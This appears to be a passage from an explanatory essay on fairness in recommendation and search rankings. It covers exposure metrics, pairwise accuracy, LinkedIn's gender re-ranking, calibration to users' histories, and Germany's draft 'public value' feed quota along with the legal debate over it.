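Diaz and colleagues object to balancing attention across different searches, because a jazz musician who was owed attention could then receive it from people searching for heavy metal. They therefore measure exposure separately for each search, averaging over the orders in which a system might show the results. Their principle, the weak version of the relevance view, is that items of the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure within any one search.

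The target comes from an imaginary ideal system that always puts relevant items first and shuffles them among themselves. If there are m relevant items, each has a target equal to the average weight of the first m positions:

target = (w(1) + w(2) + … + w(m)) / m

The loss is the sum of the squared gaps between each item's exposure and its target, which can be split into three parts:

loss = Σ exposure² − 2 × Σ (exposure × target) + Σ target²

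The first part is the disparity, which is smallest when shares are equal. The second rewards a system for giving exposure to relevant items, and the third does not depend on the system.

Suppose a search has two relevant tracks and one irrelevant track, and the three positions have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The targets are 0.75 for each relevant track and 0.25 for the irrelevant one. A fixed list with the relevant tracks on top has a loss of 0.125, because the same relevant track always comes first. Shuffling all three tracks raises the loss to 0.167, because the irrelevant track gets too much exposure. Shuffling only the two relevant tracks reduces the loss to zero.

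Diaz and colleagues trained a model directly on this loss, using the same 10,000 web searches as in their test of demographic parity. The model scored 0.238 on their summary measure of the trade-off between disparity and relevance, compared with 0.229 for two models trained only for relevance. The improvement was small but statistically significant.

This approach avoids the problem with large catalogues, because relevant items always come before irrelevant ones. But the result depends on how finely the grades divide items, and grades finer than the evidence supports bring back the original problem. If each of the six job candidates has a separate grade, the ideal system always ranks them from 0.82 down to 0.77, and the women's average exposure of 0.39 counts as perfectly fair. If all six have the grade "suitable", each has a target exposure of 0.55.

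Diaz and colleagues also warn that if members of an under-represented group tend to have lower relevance grades, the ideal system will under-expose them, and suggest a different target in such cases.

### Pairwise accuracy

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid having to give every item a relevance score. They look at pairs of items where the consumer clicked one and not the other, and check how often the system had ranked the clicked item higher:

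pairwise accuracy = P(clicked item ranks above unclicked item)

A system is fair on this measure if it is equally accurate whichever group the clicked item belongs to. To avoid rewarding clickbait, Beutel and colleagues compare only items that people engaged with equally after clicking, for example by spending a similar amount of time on them.

Overall accuracy can hide a preference for one group. Suppose there are three items from group A and three from group B:

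- In the order A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, the consumer clicks A1, which ranks above two of the other five items.
- In the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, the consumer clicks B1, which also ranks above two of the other five.

The accuracy is 2/5 in both cases. But A1 ranks above two of the three B items, while B1 ranks below every A item even though it is the one the consumer wanted. Beutel and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

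In a small proportion of requests, the researchers put two randomly chosen candidate items in second and third place, in random order, to keep position from influencing the clicks. The method only examines items that are already candidates, so it cannot detect when a group's items never reach the ranking stage.

They applied this to a large commercial recommender system, comparing a sensitive group that made up about 0.2 per cent of items with all other items. In pairs from different groups, accuracy was 35.6 per cent higher when the clicked item was outside the sensitive group. The overall gap was 8.3 per cent. They then retrained the model with a penalty for predicting one group's clicks better than the other's. This cut the gap in cross-group pairs from 35.6 to 2.6 per cent and the overall gap from 8.3 to 2.5 per cent.

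The gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell for the other items, although their accuracy in mixed pairs remained about as high as in pairs drawn only from those items. Most live tests showed no change in overall engagement, which is reassuring for the operator but not surprising, since the intervention was designed to help only one item in 500.

### LinkedIn's candidate search

The best-documented use of a relevance-based target is LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. For each search, the tool sets a target equal to the mix of women and men among everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019, *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*). If 48,000 women and 32,000 men qualify, the target is 60 per cent women. This is the same as giving every qualified candidate a relevance of 1 and everyone else 0.

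The tool then builds the list from the top. If the target for women is 40 per cent, the first k results must include at least 0.4 × k women, rounded down, and at most 0.4 × k, rounded up. So the first four results must include one or two women, and the first five must include exactly two. At each position, the tool checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from that group. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

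Geyik and colleagues measure the result with skew, the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. If men's target is 40 per cent and they make up 20 per cent of the first 100 results, their skew is ln(0.5), or −0.69. A skew of zero means the group's actual share matches its target.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw re-ranked results.

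| Outcome | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum at every position | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-represented gender, first 100 results | −0.259 | −0.011 |

The second row means that the worse-represented gender typically had about 77 per cent of its target share before the change and 99 per cent after it. The number of messages that recruiters sent, and the number that candidates answered positively, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all recruiters worldwide.

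The test is strong evidence that a large service can meet such a target without putting off its customers. It is weaker evidence that women benefited, because the published message counts are not broken down by gender. The method also depends on correct gender labels, as Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with inferred labels showed.

Under LinkedIn's target, a person is qualified if they meet the recruiter's criteria. Suppose women are 3,000 of the 10,000 engineers who match a search. If the recruiter adds a requirement for ten years of unbroken employment, and women are 1,000 of the 6,000 engineers who remain, the target share for women falls from 30 to 17 per cent. The re-ranking will match the new target just as closely, whether or not the job needs unbroken employment.

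### Right totals, wrong items

A system can make bad or unfair recommendations and still score well on a metric that adds up exposure by group before comparing it with relevance. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes such a metric, used in a competition on searching academic papers. It subtracts each author group's share of relevance from its share of exposure.

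A service can give each group a share of exposure that matches its share of relevance and still expose the wrong items. Suppose groups A and B each have one track that suits a listener and one that doesn't, so each group has 50 per cent of the relevance. If the service gives half its exposure to B's suitable track and half to A's unsuitable one, each group's share of exposure matches its share of relevance, but the artist who made A's suitable track gets no exposure.

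The other is to show items to the wrong people. Suppose A's only track is jazz and B's is heavy metal, and the service has one fan of each. If it plays the metal track to the jazz fan and the jazz track to the metal fan, each group still has half the exposure and half the relevance, but neither listener is likely to stay for the whole song.

Beutel and colleagues similarly found that, before retraining, the commercial system ranked the sensitive group's items higher in mixed pairs about as often as people chose those items. The totals were right despite the 35.6 per cent gap in accuracy. For example, if people prefer the group's item in 30 of 100 pairs, a system could rank the group's items first in 30 pairs chosen at random. Its totals would match people's preferences, but it would be right in only 30 per cent of the cases where people wanted the group's item and in 70 per cent of the others.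 After retraining, the system ranked the group's items higher more often than people chose them, so correcting the errors meant departing from proportional totals.

One repair is to calculate the gap between each item's actual and target exposure before adding up the gaps by group. Ekstrand and colleagues took a step towards this in the 2022 TREC competition. For the task in which editors could see different lists, they calculated a target for each article from its relevance to the query and how much work it needed. Suppose a query has two relevant articles that need a lot of work and three that need less. The first two equally share the exposure of positions 1 and 2, and the other three equally share that of positions 3 to 5. With the competition's attention weights, the target is 1 for each of the first two articles and 0.52 for each of the other three.

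This repair is only partial if the gaps keep their signs. For any group:

Σ (actual − target) = Σ actual − Σ target

Adding up signed gaps therefore gives the same result as comparing the totals, and one article's excess exposure can still cancel another's shortage. The formulas in the 2022 overview have this weakness because they add up actual and target exposure by group before squaring the difference. They score each query separately, though, so extra exposure in one search cannot make up for a shortage in another.

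The results of that task suggest that matching relevance had little influence on the score. The entry with the lowest loss, 1.12, scored 0.049 on the part of the metric that rewards relevance. The entry that scored best on that part, with 0.112, had the second-highest loss, 3.40. Almost all the difference in loss came from how evenly the systems spread exposure over the competition's millions of groups.

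A full fix has to square the gaps, or take their absolute values, before adding them up. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) defines six metrics that differ in whether they consider consumers and items individually or in groups. In the jazz and metal example, each track has one unit too much exposure to one listener and one unit too little to the other. A metric that adds up the gaps over listeners before squaring gives 0, a perfect score, while one that squares each gap and then averages gives 1.

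The group comparison is still necessary alongside item-level gaps, because a large average gap may only mean that the service makes poor recommendations for everyone. Comparing the average squared gap in each group shows whether the errors are larger for one group.

Pooling data across users can also make a fair system look unfair. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022) compares two ways to measure the gap between groups, both counting only items relevant to the user. One measures the gap for each user and averages the results. The other pools all relevant user-item pairs before measuring the gap. Suppose one listener likes one track from group A and one from group B, and each gets half of her attention. A second listener likes nine tracks from A and one from B, and each gets a tenth of his. Neither listener's recommendations favour a group, so the average gap is zero. In the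 pooled data, A's tracks average 0.14 and B's average 0.30, because most of A's tracks share the second listener's attention with nine others. The first measure shows that the service treats relevant tracks equally for each listener. The second is closer to what artists in group A experience.

### Who decides what is relevant

These methods all get their measure of relevance from different places. Singh and Joachims assume that true relevance is known but expect services to use estimates. Biega and colleagues use the system's predictions, which they call the best available evidence. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) likewise defines a group's relevance as the average inferred relevance of its items.

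The metric cannot detect errors in the relevance predictions if the same predictions produce both the ranking and the target. Suppose the job site's model underestimates the three women's average relevance as 0.60 instead of 0.78. Their target falls from 49.1 to 42.6 per cent. A ranking that gives them 42.6 per cent of exposure will then get a perfect score, even though the model's error has left them under-exposed.

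Human judgements of relevance provide an independent check. The TREC organisers took relevance from lists of articles that Wikipedia volunteers had compiled for each topic, so a search system that overlooked articles about a region could not lower that region's target. But Ekstrand and colleagues warn that almost all of the lists were incomplete, so a missing article was not necessarily irrelevant. If volunteers had listed too few articles about Africa, Africa's share of relevance would have been too low.

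Human judges are also better suited to some subjects than others. An editor can tell whether an article is about railways, but nobody can judge for a stranger whether she will like a song. For music, the closest thing to a judgement of relevance is the listener's own response. Randomised pairs like those in Beutel and colleagues' experiment remove the effect of position from that response, but not the effects of the listener's prejudices or of what the service has played her before.

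## Shares that follow each consumer's past choices

A service can also take its target from the listener's own history. Suppose the person who receives the ten-track list has played 2,000 tracks, and artists in group A made 300 of them, or 15 per cent. If her recommendations should match her past plays, A's target is 15 per cent. The list gives A 16.1 per cent of the exposure, which is 1.1 points above this target but 33.9 points below the target under equal shares.

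Researchers call this kind of matching calibration. The term comes from *Calibrated Recommendations* by Steck (2018), a Netflix researcher. In his example, a person who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films can reasonably expect about 70 per cent of her recommendations to be romance and 30 per cent action. She would have grounds to complain if the service dropped action films altogether, or if it filled half her list with them to give action films more exposure.

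### Why ranking for accuracy crowds out minor interests

The usual tests measure a system's accuracy by how well it predicts which films a person went on to play. Steck showed that maximising accuracy can remove a minor interest from the recommendations. Suppose the system knows only that a person's plays are 70 per cent romance and 30 per cent action. Each romance film it recommends then has a 70 per cent chance of being correct, and each action film a 30 per cent chance. A list of only romance films will be right 70 per cent of the time, while picking the genre at random in the proportions 70 to 30 will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

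Knowing more about individual films may not help. In MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. This person plays romance 2.33 times as often as action. If the top film has the same share of plays within each genre, the tenth romance film is slightly more likely to be played than the top action film, so the ten most likely films are all romance.

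This result depends on counting every correct prediction as equally valuable. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) instead assumes that the person will watch only one film. She is in the mood for romance with probability 0.7 and for action with probability 0.3, and films in the other genre are worth nothing to her. The value of each film in the right genre varies at random, following an exponential distribution. An extra film helps only if it is better than those in its genre already on the list, so the first romance film adds 0.7 units of expected value, the second 0.35 and the third 0.23. The first action film adds 0.3, which is more than the third romance film. Choosing the ten largest gains produces seven romance films and three action films, so on these assumptions the calibrated list serves the consumer best.

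### Measuring and correcting the mix

Steck's metric compares two distributions. The target p(g) is the share of genre or group g in the person's past plays, and the measured share q(g) is its share of the recommended list, with attention weights if desired. The distance is the KL divergence:

C = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g)/q̃(g)), where q̃(g) = 0.99 × q(g) + 0.01 × p(g)

The small adjustment to q keeps the result finite when a genre is missing from the list. C is about 0.0005 for the ten-track list and would be about 0.55 if the list had no A tracks. Steck chose KL divergence because its sensitivity to small groups protects minor interests.

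To correct the mix, Steck re-ranks the system's suggestions to find the list that maximises:

(1 − λ) × (sum of predicted scores) − λ × C

The setting λ runs from 0, where calibration has no effect, to 1, where the scores have no effect. The method builds the list one film at a time, each time adding the film that most improves the total. Steck tested it on about 10 million plays by 140,000 MovieLens users, hiding 1 per cent of the plays to measure accuracy.

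| λ | Hidden plays found, top 10 | C, top 10 | Hidden plays found, top 50 | C, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.677 | 46.4% | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.274 | 46.4% | 0.141 |
| 0.95 | 12.1% | 0.065 | 45.3% | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.054 | 41.7% | 0.009 |

In short lists, a moderate setting removed most of the imbalance and lost few correct predictions, but strict calibration lost more than half of them. Longer lists could be both calibrated and accurate. Before re-ranking, documentaries were almost absent from the top 50 for the tenth of users with the least calibrated lists, although they made up about 3 per cent of those users' past plays.

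The target depends on how much of the listener's history counts. *Beyond Static Calibration* (2024) argues that calibration should follow changes in people's preferences. If A made up 5 per cent of her first 1,000 plays and 25 per cent of her last 1,000, A's target is 15 per cent based on her whole history but 25 per cent based on her recent plays. With the higher target, the same list gives A 8.9 points too little instead of slightly too much. Steck's formula can give recent plays more weight, but someone has to decide how much more.

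### A different target for every listener

Calibration is partly a matter of consumer fairness. Steck describes it as fairness among one person's interests, not among people, but it can also affect fairness among people. When a family shares an account, the interests of whoever uses it least may disappear from the recommendations. Leaving out a genre harms the listener, but if the categories are groups of artists instead of genres, the same calculation also divides exposure among providers.

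Calibration does not, however, fix each provider's total exposure. Suppose 900 listeners have played A's music 15 per cent of the time and another 100 have played it 60 per cent of the time. Those percentages become A's target shares in each group's lists. If everyone receives one list, perfect calibration gives A 19.5 per cent of all exposure. If the 100 fans leave the service, A's total falls to 15 per cent, even though its artists have done nothing differently.

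A's total exposure need not match its share of listening either, as in the data on books by continent. If the fans play 1,000 tracks each and the other listeners 100 each, A has 38.7 per cent of all plays, but calibrated lists still give it 19.5 per cent of exposure. Under calibration, the share A should receive depends on who is listening and how often they open the service. Steck addressed the consumer's side and left the provider's side for later work, suggesting a check of whether an item that the system recommends twice as often as another is also consumed twice as often.

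### Author gender in book recommendations

Calibration would change little if ordinary algorithms already reproduced each person's mix. Ekstrand and Kluver (2021), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, examined this for readers' leanings towards male or female authors. They found that common algorithms' recommendations reflect at least some of each reader's leaning, but how much varies greatly between algorithms. The figures below are from their August 2019 preprint, which sampled 1,000 readers from each dataset, whereas the journal article sampled 5,000.

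They combined reading records from Amazon, Goodreads and the reader community BookCrossing with library records on books and authors. They used the Library of Congress catalogue as a rough guide to all published books. The percentages cover only books whose author's gender is known.

| Source | Readers | Ratings or other interactions | Women's share of books | Women's share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
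| Library of Congress | – | – | 22.7% | – |
| Amazon | 8.0 million | 22.5 million | 30.6% | 38.9% |
| BookCrossing | 105,000 | 1.1 million | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Goodreads | 870,000 | 189 million | 37.7% | 48.2% |

On all three sites, women authors' share of reading was higher than their share of the books. Using past choices as the target would therefore give them more exposure than using the catalogue, and on Goodreads it would give them more than twice their share of the Library of Congress catalogue. That catalogue includes many old books from when few women published, so it understates women's share of new books.

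The gender labels came from a directory compiled by libraries, which records authors only as male, female or unknown. Ekstrand and Kluver chose this over guessing gender from names or photographs, but only about 29 per cent of the Amazon books, 35 per cent of the Goodreads books and 58 per cent of the BookCrossing books had a usable label. Nobody knows whether books by women are more likely to lack one.

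#### Estimating a reader's leaning

A reader with two books by women out of five and a reader with 20 out of 50 both have a share of 40 per cent, but the second figure is much better evidence of a leaning. Ekstrand and Kluver dealt with this by using a hierarchical model, which estimates individual readers and the whole population of readers together. Each reader u has an underlying probability θ(u) that a book they choose is by a woman. If u has rated n(u) books with known author gender, the number by women, y(u), follows:

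y(u) ~ Binomial(n(u), θ(u))

ln(θ(u)/(1 − θ(u))) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

In the second line, the log-odds of readers' leanings vary around an average μ with a standard deviation of σ. Estimates for people who have rated few books move towards that average, while estimates for people with long histories stay close to their observed share.

The average estimated leaning was 40 per cent women on Amazon, 42 per cent on BookCrossing and 45 per cent on Goodreads, but readers varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 29 percentage points. A single target of 45 per cent on Goodreads would be far from what most readers had chosen.

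A second equation relates each reader's leaning to the share of women in the 50 books that an algorithm recommended:

log-odds of women in the list = b + s × log-odds of women in the reader's history + random variation

If s is 1 and b is 0, the algorithm reproduces the reader's leaning exactly. If s is 0, it ignores the leaning. If s is 0.5 and b is 0, a reader whose history is 80 per cent books by women (odds of four to one) gets recommendations that are 67 per cent books by women (odds of two to one). If b is negative, a reader with an evenly balanced history gets more books by men than by women.

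#### What the algorithms passed on

When the algorithms treated every interaction as a sign of interest, most had values of s above 0.5. When they used star ratings instead, s was smaller and b was negative. The table shows the results for all Goodreads interactions.

| | Average share of women | Standard deviation across readers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' own histories | 44.8% | 26.5 points |
| Recommendations based on similar readers | 42.2% | 26.0 points |
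| Recommendations based on similar books | 49.1% | 23.8 points |
| Matrix factorisation (ALS) | 43.7% | 27.4 points |
| Matrix factorisation (BPR) | 44.6% | 31.6 points |

Both versions of matrix factorisation learn a set of numerical traits for each reader and book, but they train the model differently. BPR came closest to readers' average, so a metric based only on the total would show almost no error. But its lists varied more than the readers' histories did. This suggests that BPR exaggerated some readers' leanings and that the errors in the two directions cancelled out. Ekstrand and Kluver describe all the recommenders as more consistent than the histories, but their figures for BPR contradict this.

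An algorithm that ignores readers' personal leanings isn't necessarily better for women authors. ALS hardly personalised its lists when trained on BookCrossing's star ratings, filling 50,000 recommendation slots with 69 books. Of the recommendations whose author's gender was known, 28.6 per cent were for books by women, compared with 41 per cent of the books in the average reader's history.

#### The re-ranking test

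Ekstrand and Kluver then tested three simple re-rankers. Two aimed for equal numbers of books by women and men. The first went down the original list once and discarded any book that would make the balance worse. The second went back to the top of the list to fill each place and took the highest-ranked unused book that would not make the balance worse. The third worked like the second but aimed for each reader's own mix.

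To measure accuracy, they hid one book from each of 5,000 readers' histories and gave the system a point if it ranked that book first, half a point if second, a third of a point if third, and so on. On Goodreads interactions, the single-pass method lowered the average score by 5.6 to 11.0 per cent, and the more careful version by 1.7 to 7.1 per cent. Matching each reader's mix lowered it by at most 4.2 per cent, and raised it very slightly for one algorithm. Across all the datasets, matching the reader's mix did better than the careful equal-numbers method in 18 of 20 comparisons. The worst results came from algorithms that rarely found the hidden book even before re-ranking.

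The test favours calibration because the hidden book came from the same history that set the target. It does not measure whether a reader would have enjoyed more books by women had she seen them. The re-rankers also let through every book whose author's gender was unknown, so they changed less of each list than they would have with complete labels. The experiment shows that a service can control the gender balance with little loss of accuracy. Ekstrand and Kluver did not recommend a particular balance, since their data could not show whether women were under-represented.

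### What the history preserves

The main objection to calibration is that it preserves the effects of whatever shaped the listener's history. She may have played A's tracks only 15 per cent of the time because radio stations rarely played them or because an earlier version of the service ranked them low. A calibrated list gives A the same share again, whether or not it reflects her taste. A group missing from her history has a target of zero, as does one missing from a catalogue. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey that shares its main title with Steck's paper, notes that calibration can reduce diversity for someone whose history has only one theme.

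The objection is stronger for an artist's gender than for a genre. Someone who has watched 70 romance films probably likes romance, but someone who has read 70 books by men may have no preference for men. She may like military history, where most of the books she found were by men. If she then takes up crime fiction, calibration by gender would apply the old proportion to a genre where she has never expressed a preference.

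Supporters can reply, as defenders of a catalogue target do, that calibration at least adds no further skew, and that it doesn't require the service to decide what people ought to like. Ranking for accuracy could reduce A's 15 per cent to nothing, and in the BookCrossing result, women's share of an algorithm's recommendations was much smaller than their share of readers' own choices. But this reply doesn't help artists whose complaint is about the 15 per cent itself. It also holds only for the categories the service calibrates. A list can match a reader's genres perfectly and contain no work by women. Steck's method can include a separate term for each kind of category, but somebody has to choose the categories and their weights.

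### Combining personal histories with a platform's target

Steck recognised that a calibrated list could keep people in a filter bubble, where they see only more of what they already know. He therefore proposed mixing the person's history with a second distribution, p₀, that gives every category some exposure:

target = β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g)

The second distribution could be equal shares or the average mix of all users. With equal shares and a β of 0.2, A's target rises from 15 to 22 per cent for the listener in the example and falls from 60 to 58 per cent for each of A's fans. Steck added the second distribution to broaden what consumers see, but it also guarantees some exposure to groups missing from a person's history.

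*Target-aware Aggregate Diversification in Recommendation* (2021), by Abdollahpouri, Anderton and colleagues, most of whom worked at Spotify, describes a method in which the platform decides what percentage of recommendations each group of items should receive. One version uses only that target and the relevance of the items. The other also tries to keep each user's list close to the mix of groups in their past choices, which the researchers treat as a sign of how much diversity the user will tolerate.

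They tested both versions on a smaller MovieLens dataset, dividing films into popular, middling and obscure. One target gave the three groups 20, 60 and 20 per cent of recommendations. The other split recommendations equally between middling and obscure films and included no popular ones. For each target, they separately measured how far the recommendations were from the platform's target and from users' histories, along with accuracy and the number of different films recommended. The method could move recommendations towards a chosen target while keeping them fairly relevant. The loss of relevance depended on how feasible the target was, given users' histories.

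For example, suppose the music service wants A to have 30 per cent of exposure and gives equal weight to the squared distance from that target and from each listener's history. The best compromise is halfway between the two, which is 22.5 per cent for the 900 listeners and 45 per cent for the 100 fans. A's overall share is then 24.8 per cent, more than the 19.5 per cent it would get from calibration alone but 5.2 points below the target. The service can close the remaining gap only by moving some listeners' recommendations further from their past choices.

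## Targets set by law, by editors or by the people affected

Someone at the music service chose the 30 per cent target in the last example, rather than deriving it from listeners' histories. Many people think this is the only honest way to get a target, because data can show what share of exposure a group has but not what share it ought to have. On this view, the target has to come from someone with the authority to decide, such as a parliament, a news site's editors or the artists themselves.

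### The case for a decision

Copying a target from a population still requires a decision about which population to copy. Group A's target can be 20, 30 or 50 per cent depending on that choice, and more data about the service would not show which is right. The TREC organisers also made a decision when they gave relevant articles and world population equal weight. If someone has to choose, it seems better for them to choose openly and answer for the result.

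In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of fair procedure. A criminal trial aims at a result that is correct independently of the trial, which is convicting the guilty. A fair bet has no such result, so any outcome is fair as long as nobody cheated. If choosing a target distribution is like the bet, only who decides and how they decide matter.

A good procedure can plausibly settle the choice among targets that reasonable people could defend, such as 20, 30 or 50 per cent for group A, but it cannot make every target fair. A majority could vote to give an ethnic minority's musicians no exposure at all, and the vote would not make this fair.

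Norman Daniels and James Sabin described such procedures in the 1990s for health insurers, which have to refuse to cover some treatments even though patients and doctors disagree about which. They argued that people can accept a decision they dislike if the reasons are public and relevant, if they can appeal, and if someone enforces these conditions. A music service could meet most of this standard by publishing its target and its reasons, and by letting artists challenge their group labels.

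### Targets that correct past exclusion

One of Moulin's four grounds for distributing a good, compensation for disadvantage, can justify a target above any share that a group has now. Suppose group A should have received 30 per cent of exposure over the past four years but received only 16 per cent. Raising its share to 30 per cent would end the shortfall but would not make up for the exposure already lost. To average 30 per cent over eight years, A would need 44 per cent for the next four, after which its target would return to 30.

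Other corrective targets are meant to change who enters a field. If few women make electronic music because few have become known for it, a service could give women 40 per cent of exposure in the genre until they make up 40 per cent of its new artists. The target would then end, whether or not anyone had been repaid. It depends on a prediction that more exposure will bring more women into the genre, and the service should drop it if the prediction proves false.

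Critics can object that repayment burdens and benefits the wrong people. Some of the women who lost exposure have given up music, while a man who releases his first song today has gained nothing from their exclusion. Supporters can reply that established artists still benefit from followers and play counts they won against weaker competition. This is a good reason to take slots from established artists, but a re-ranker that uses only gender labels also takes them from male newcomers.

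The law may also limit corrective targets, at least for jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in fields where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because employers still had to consider reasons specific to the male candidate. These cases concerned decisions by public employers, so they do not directly settle what a job site may do with its rankings, but they suggest that a fixed share is riskier than a preference that allows exceptions.

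### Germany's quota for social media feeds

Germany's 16 states, which are responsible for media law, are considering a target for social media. In October 2026, their joint broadcasting commission published a consultation draft of the second part of the Digital Media State Treaty. *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen*, a November 2026 article in the ver.di trade union magazine Menschen Machen Medien, describes the main provisions, which would apply to platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Google Discover.

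Under the draft, at least every fifth recommendation in a feed would have to lead to a provider with "public value" status. The states want to protect diversity and quality journalism, and they argue that platforms' algorithms favour lurid and emotional content. Similar rules already cover the menus of smart televisions, and the draft would extend them to individual items in a personal feed.

The route to this status depends on the provider:

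| Provider | How it would get public value status |
|---|---|
| Public broadcasters | Automatically |
| The private channels RTL and Sat.1 | Automatically, because they have to broadcast regional programmes |
| Online press that accepts the German Press Council's code and complaints procedure | Automatically under the draft, but the states have not finally agreed |
| Other journalistic providers | By applying to a state media authority |

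Applicants would have to show that they contribute especially to diversity. The media authorities would look at spending on news, documentaries, regional and local information, editorial staff and accessibility for disabled people. They could withdraw the status for serious and persistent breaches of journalistic standards.

The states have not settled the exact quota either. According to kath.net's *Medienpolitik* (2026), a Catholic news site's article based on a report by Apollo News, the commission's reason for 20 per cent is that adverts usually take up a similar share of a feed. That is a reason to think users will tolerate the quota, but it does not show how much exposure journalism deserves, so a state could accept it and still want 10 or 30 per cent.

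It is also undecided whether the items must be especially relevant to public opinion. Without that condition, a platform could meet the quota with quiz shows and football highlights from a public broadcaster, which would add little to the diversity of opinion.

The quota would be a default that users could turn off. The draft lets them favour or hide particular sources, and the government office of Rhineland-Palatinate, which chairs the commission, told Menschen Machen Medien that they could also disable the automatic recommendations. If 30 per cent of users disabled the quota and everyone saw the same number of posts, the guaranteed share across the platform would fall from 20 to 14 per cent. The option protects consumers from recommendations they don't want, but the people who use it may be those the states most want to reach.

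Another provision would help publishers without setting a share. Platforms would have to allow links to outside journalism free of charge, and could not demote a post for containing one. A regulator can check this by comparing similar posts with and without links, so nobody has to decide how much exposure the posts should get in total. The campaign Save Social wants the rule to cover everyone's links, including those of clubs, artists and private individuals.

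The consultation closed on 13 November. If the states agree on a text, all 16 state parliaments will have to ratify it.

### Who may decide what has public value

The German states named independence, distance from the state and diversity as principles of German media law in *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (Rundfunkkommission der Länder, 2025), the outline that preceded the draft. Much of the dispute is about whether a quota for approved media is compatible with independence and distance from the state.

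The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn thinks it is. He told Menschen Machen Medien that the criteria are quantitative and involve no political judgement, so a right-wing outlet that met them could qualify. He wants the states to try out the quota because the platforms have growing influence on opinion. Jörg Frederik Ferreau, another media lawyer, agrees that the status must not depend on an outlet's politics but objects to the automatic routes. A newspaper that accepts the Press Council's code does not necessarily invest more in diversity, and neither does a public channel that specialises in entertainment. In his view, giving such outlets the status without examining them could violate the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

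The states could meet Ferreau's objection by changing the draft, for example by making everyone apply. Other critics reject the quota altogether. In *Skall staten bestämma vad som visas i sociala medier?*, a post on a Swedish free speech blog, Alexandersson (2026) accepts that platforms would still choose the individual items to suit their users. But he argues that nobody can judge objectively which information is suitable, and that a quota for approved media violates Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to receive information without interference by public authorities. Article 10's second paragraph permits restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, so critics would have to show that the quota fails this test.

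*Digitale-Medien-Staatsvertrag* (2026), an article opposing the draft in the German far-right magazine ZUERST!, reports that the US government has also objected. It says the State Department asked how the media authorities would prevent the quota from being used to censor viewpoints, and how journalists without the status would be protected from losing their audience. The department reportedly prefers more choice for users and more transparency.

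The worry about lost audiences arises because providers compete for the same exposure. If approved media now have 5 per cent of a feed and the quota raises their share to 20 per cent, everyone else's share falls from 95 to 80 per cent. If the platform spread the loss evenly, an independent journalist without approved status would lose about a sixth of her exposure, even though she might be a better journalist than some of those who gained.

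ZUERST! adds that state parliaments choose some or all members of the councils that elect the heads of the media authorities. This is a reason for precise criteria and a right of appeal, although it does not show that the authorities would favour the governing parties.

In its *Stellungnahme zu den Eckpunkten des Digitalen Medienstaatsvertrags* (2026), written in May about the earlier outline, the digital industry association BVDW argues that national rules for online intermediaries usually conflict with European law where the EU has already harmonised the field. Under the country-of-origin principle, a company generally follows the rules of the member state where it is based. BVDW also expects separate national rules to burden small and innovative companies most. These objections concern which government may set a target, so they would apply equally to a target of 5 per cent.

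The plans also have supporters. In September 2026, VAUNET, the association of private broadcasters, welcomed what was then known of them. An economic report for the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, one of the state media authorities, recommends making journalistic content easier to find on social media, in search engines and in generative AI applications, because a few companies dominate access to it. In their 2025 outline, the states had already considered requiring AI services to cite and link to their sources, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

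### Floors and full distributions

The German quota is a floor, which is a minimum share for one group. A full target distribution treats an excess as a departure from the target as much as a shortage, but a floor counts only the shortage. With T as the target share and M as the measured share, the shortfall from a floor is:

max(0, T − M)

If public value media receive 26 per cent of a feed, they are six points above a target of exactly 20 per cent, but they meet a 20 per cent floor. A feed made up entirely of public broadcasting would also meet the floor.

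A floor is easier to agree on because it leaves most of the distribution open. The German states do not have to decide how much exposure comedians or fitness coaches should get. But a platform can meet a floor, like any other group target, by favouring one member of the group. As described, the draft would let a platform fill every fifth place with the same large broadcaster and give no places to a local newspaper with the same status.

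Since 1996, many French radio stations have had to ensure that 40 per cent of the songs they play at peak listening hours are in French, with half of those coming from new artists or new releases. Some stations met the quota by repeating a few hits, so a 2016 law changed how plays are counted. If a station's ten most-played French songs account for more than half of its French plays, the excess no longer counts towards the quota. Suppose a station plays 1,000 songs, of which 400 are French, and the top ten account for 240 of the 400. Only 200 of those 240 plays count, which reduces the station's French share to 36 per cent, below the quota.

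### Catalogue quotas and exposure quotas

The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, revised in 2018, requires at least 30 per cent of an on-demand service's catalogue to be European works. It also requires television broadcasters, where practicable, to give European works most of their airtime, not counting news, sport, games and advertising.

A streaming service can meet a catalogue quota without changing what anyone watches. Suppose it has 1,000 films, of which 250 are European. It can reach a 30 per cent European share by adding 72 cheap European films that it never recommends, or by removing 167 non-European films. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the share is based on the number of titles, and each season of a series is one title, so an obscure documentary counts as much as a season of the most popular drama.

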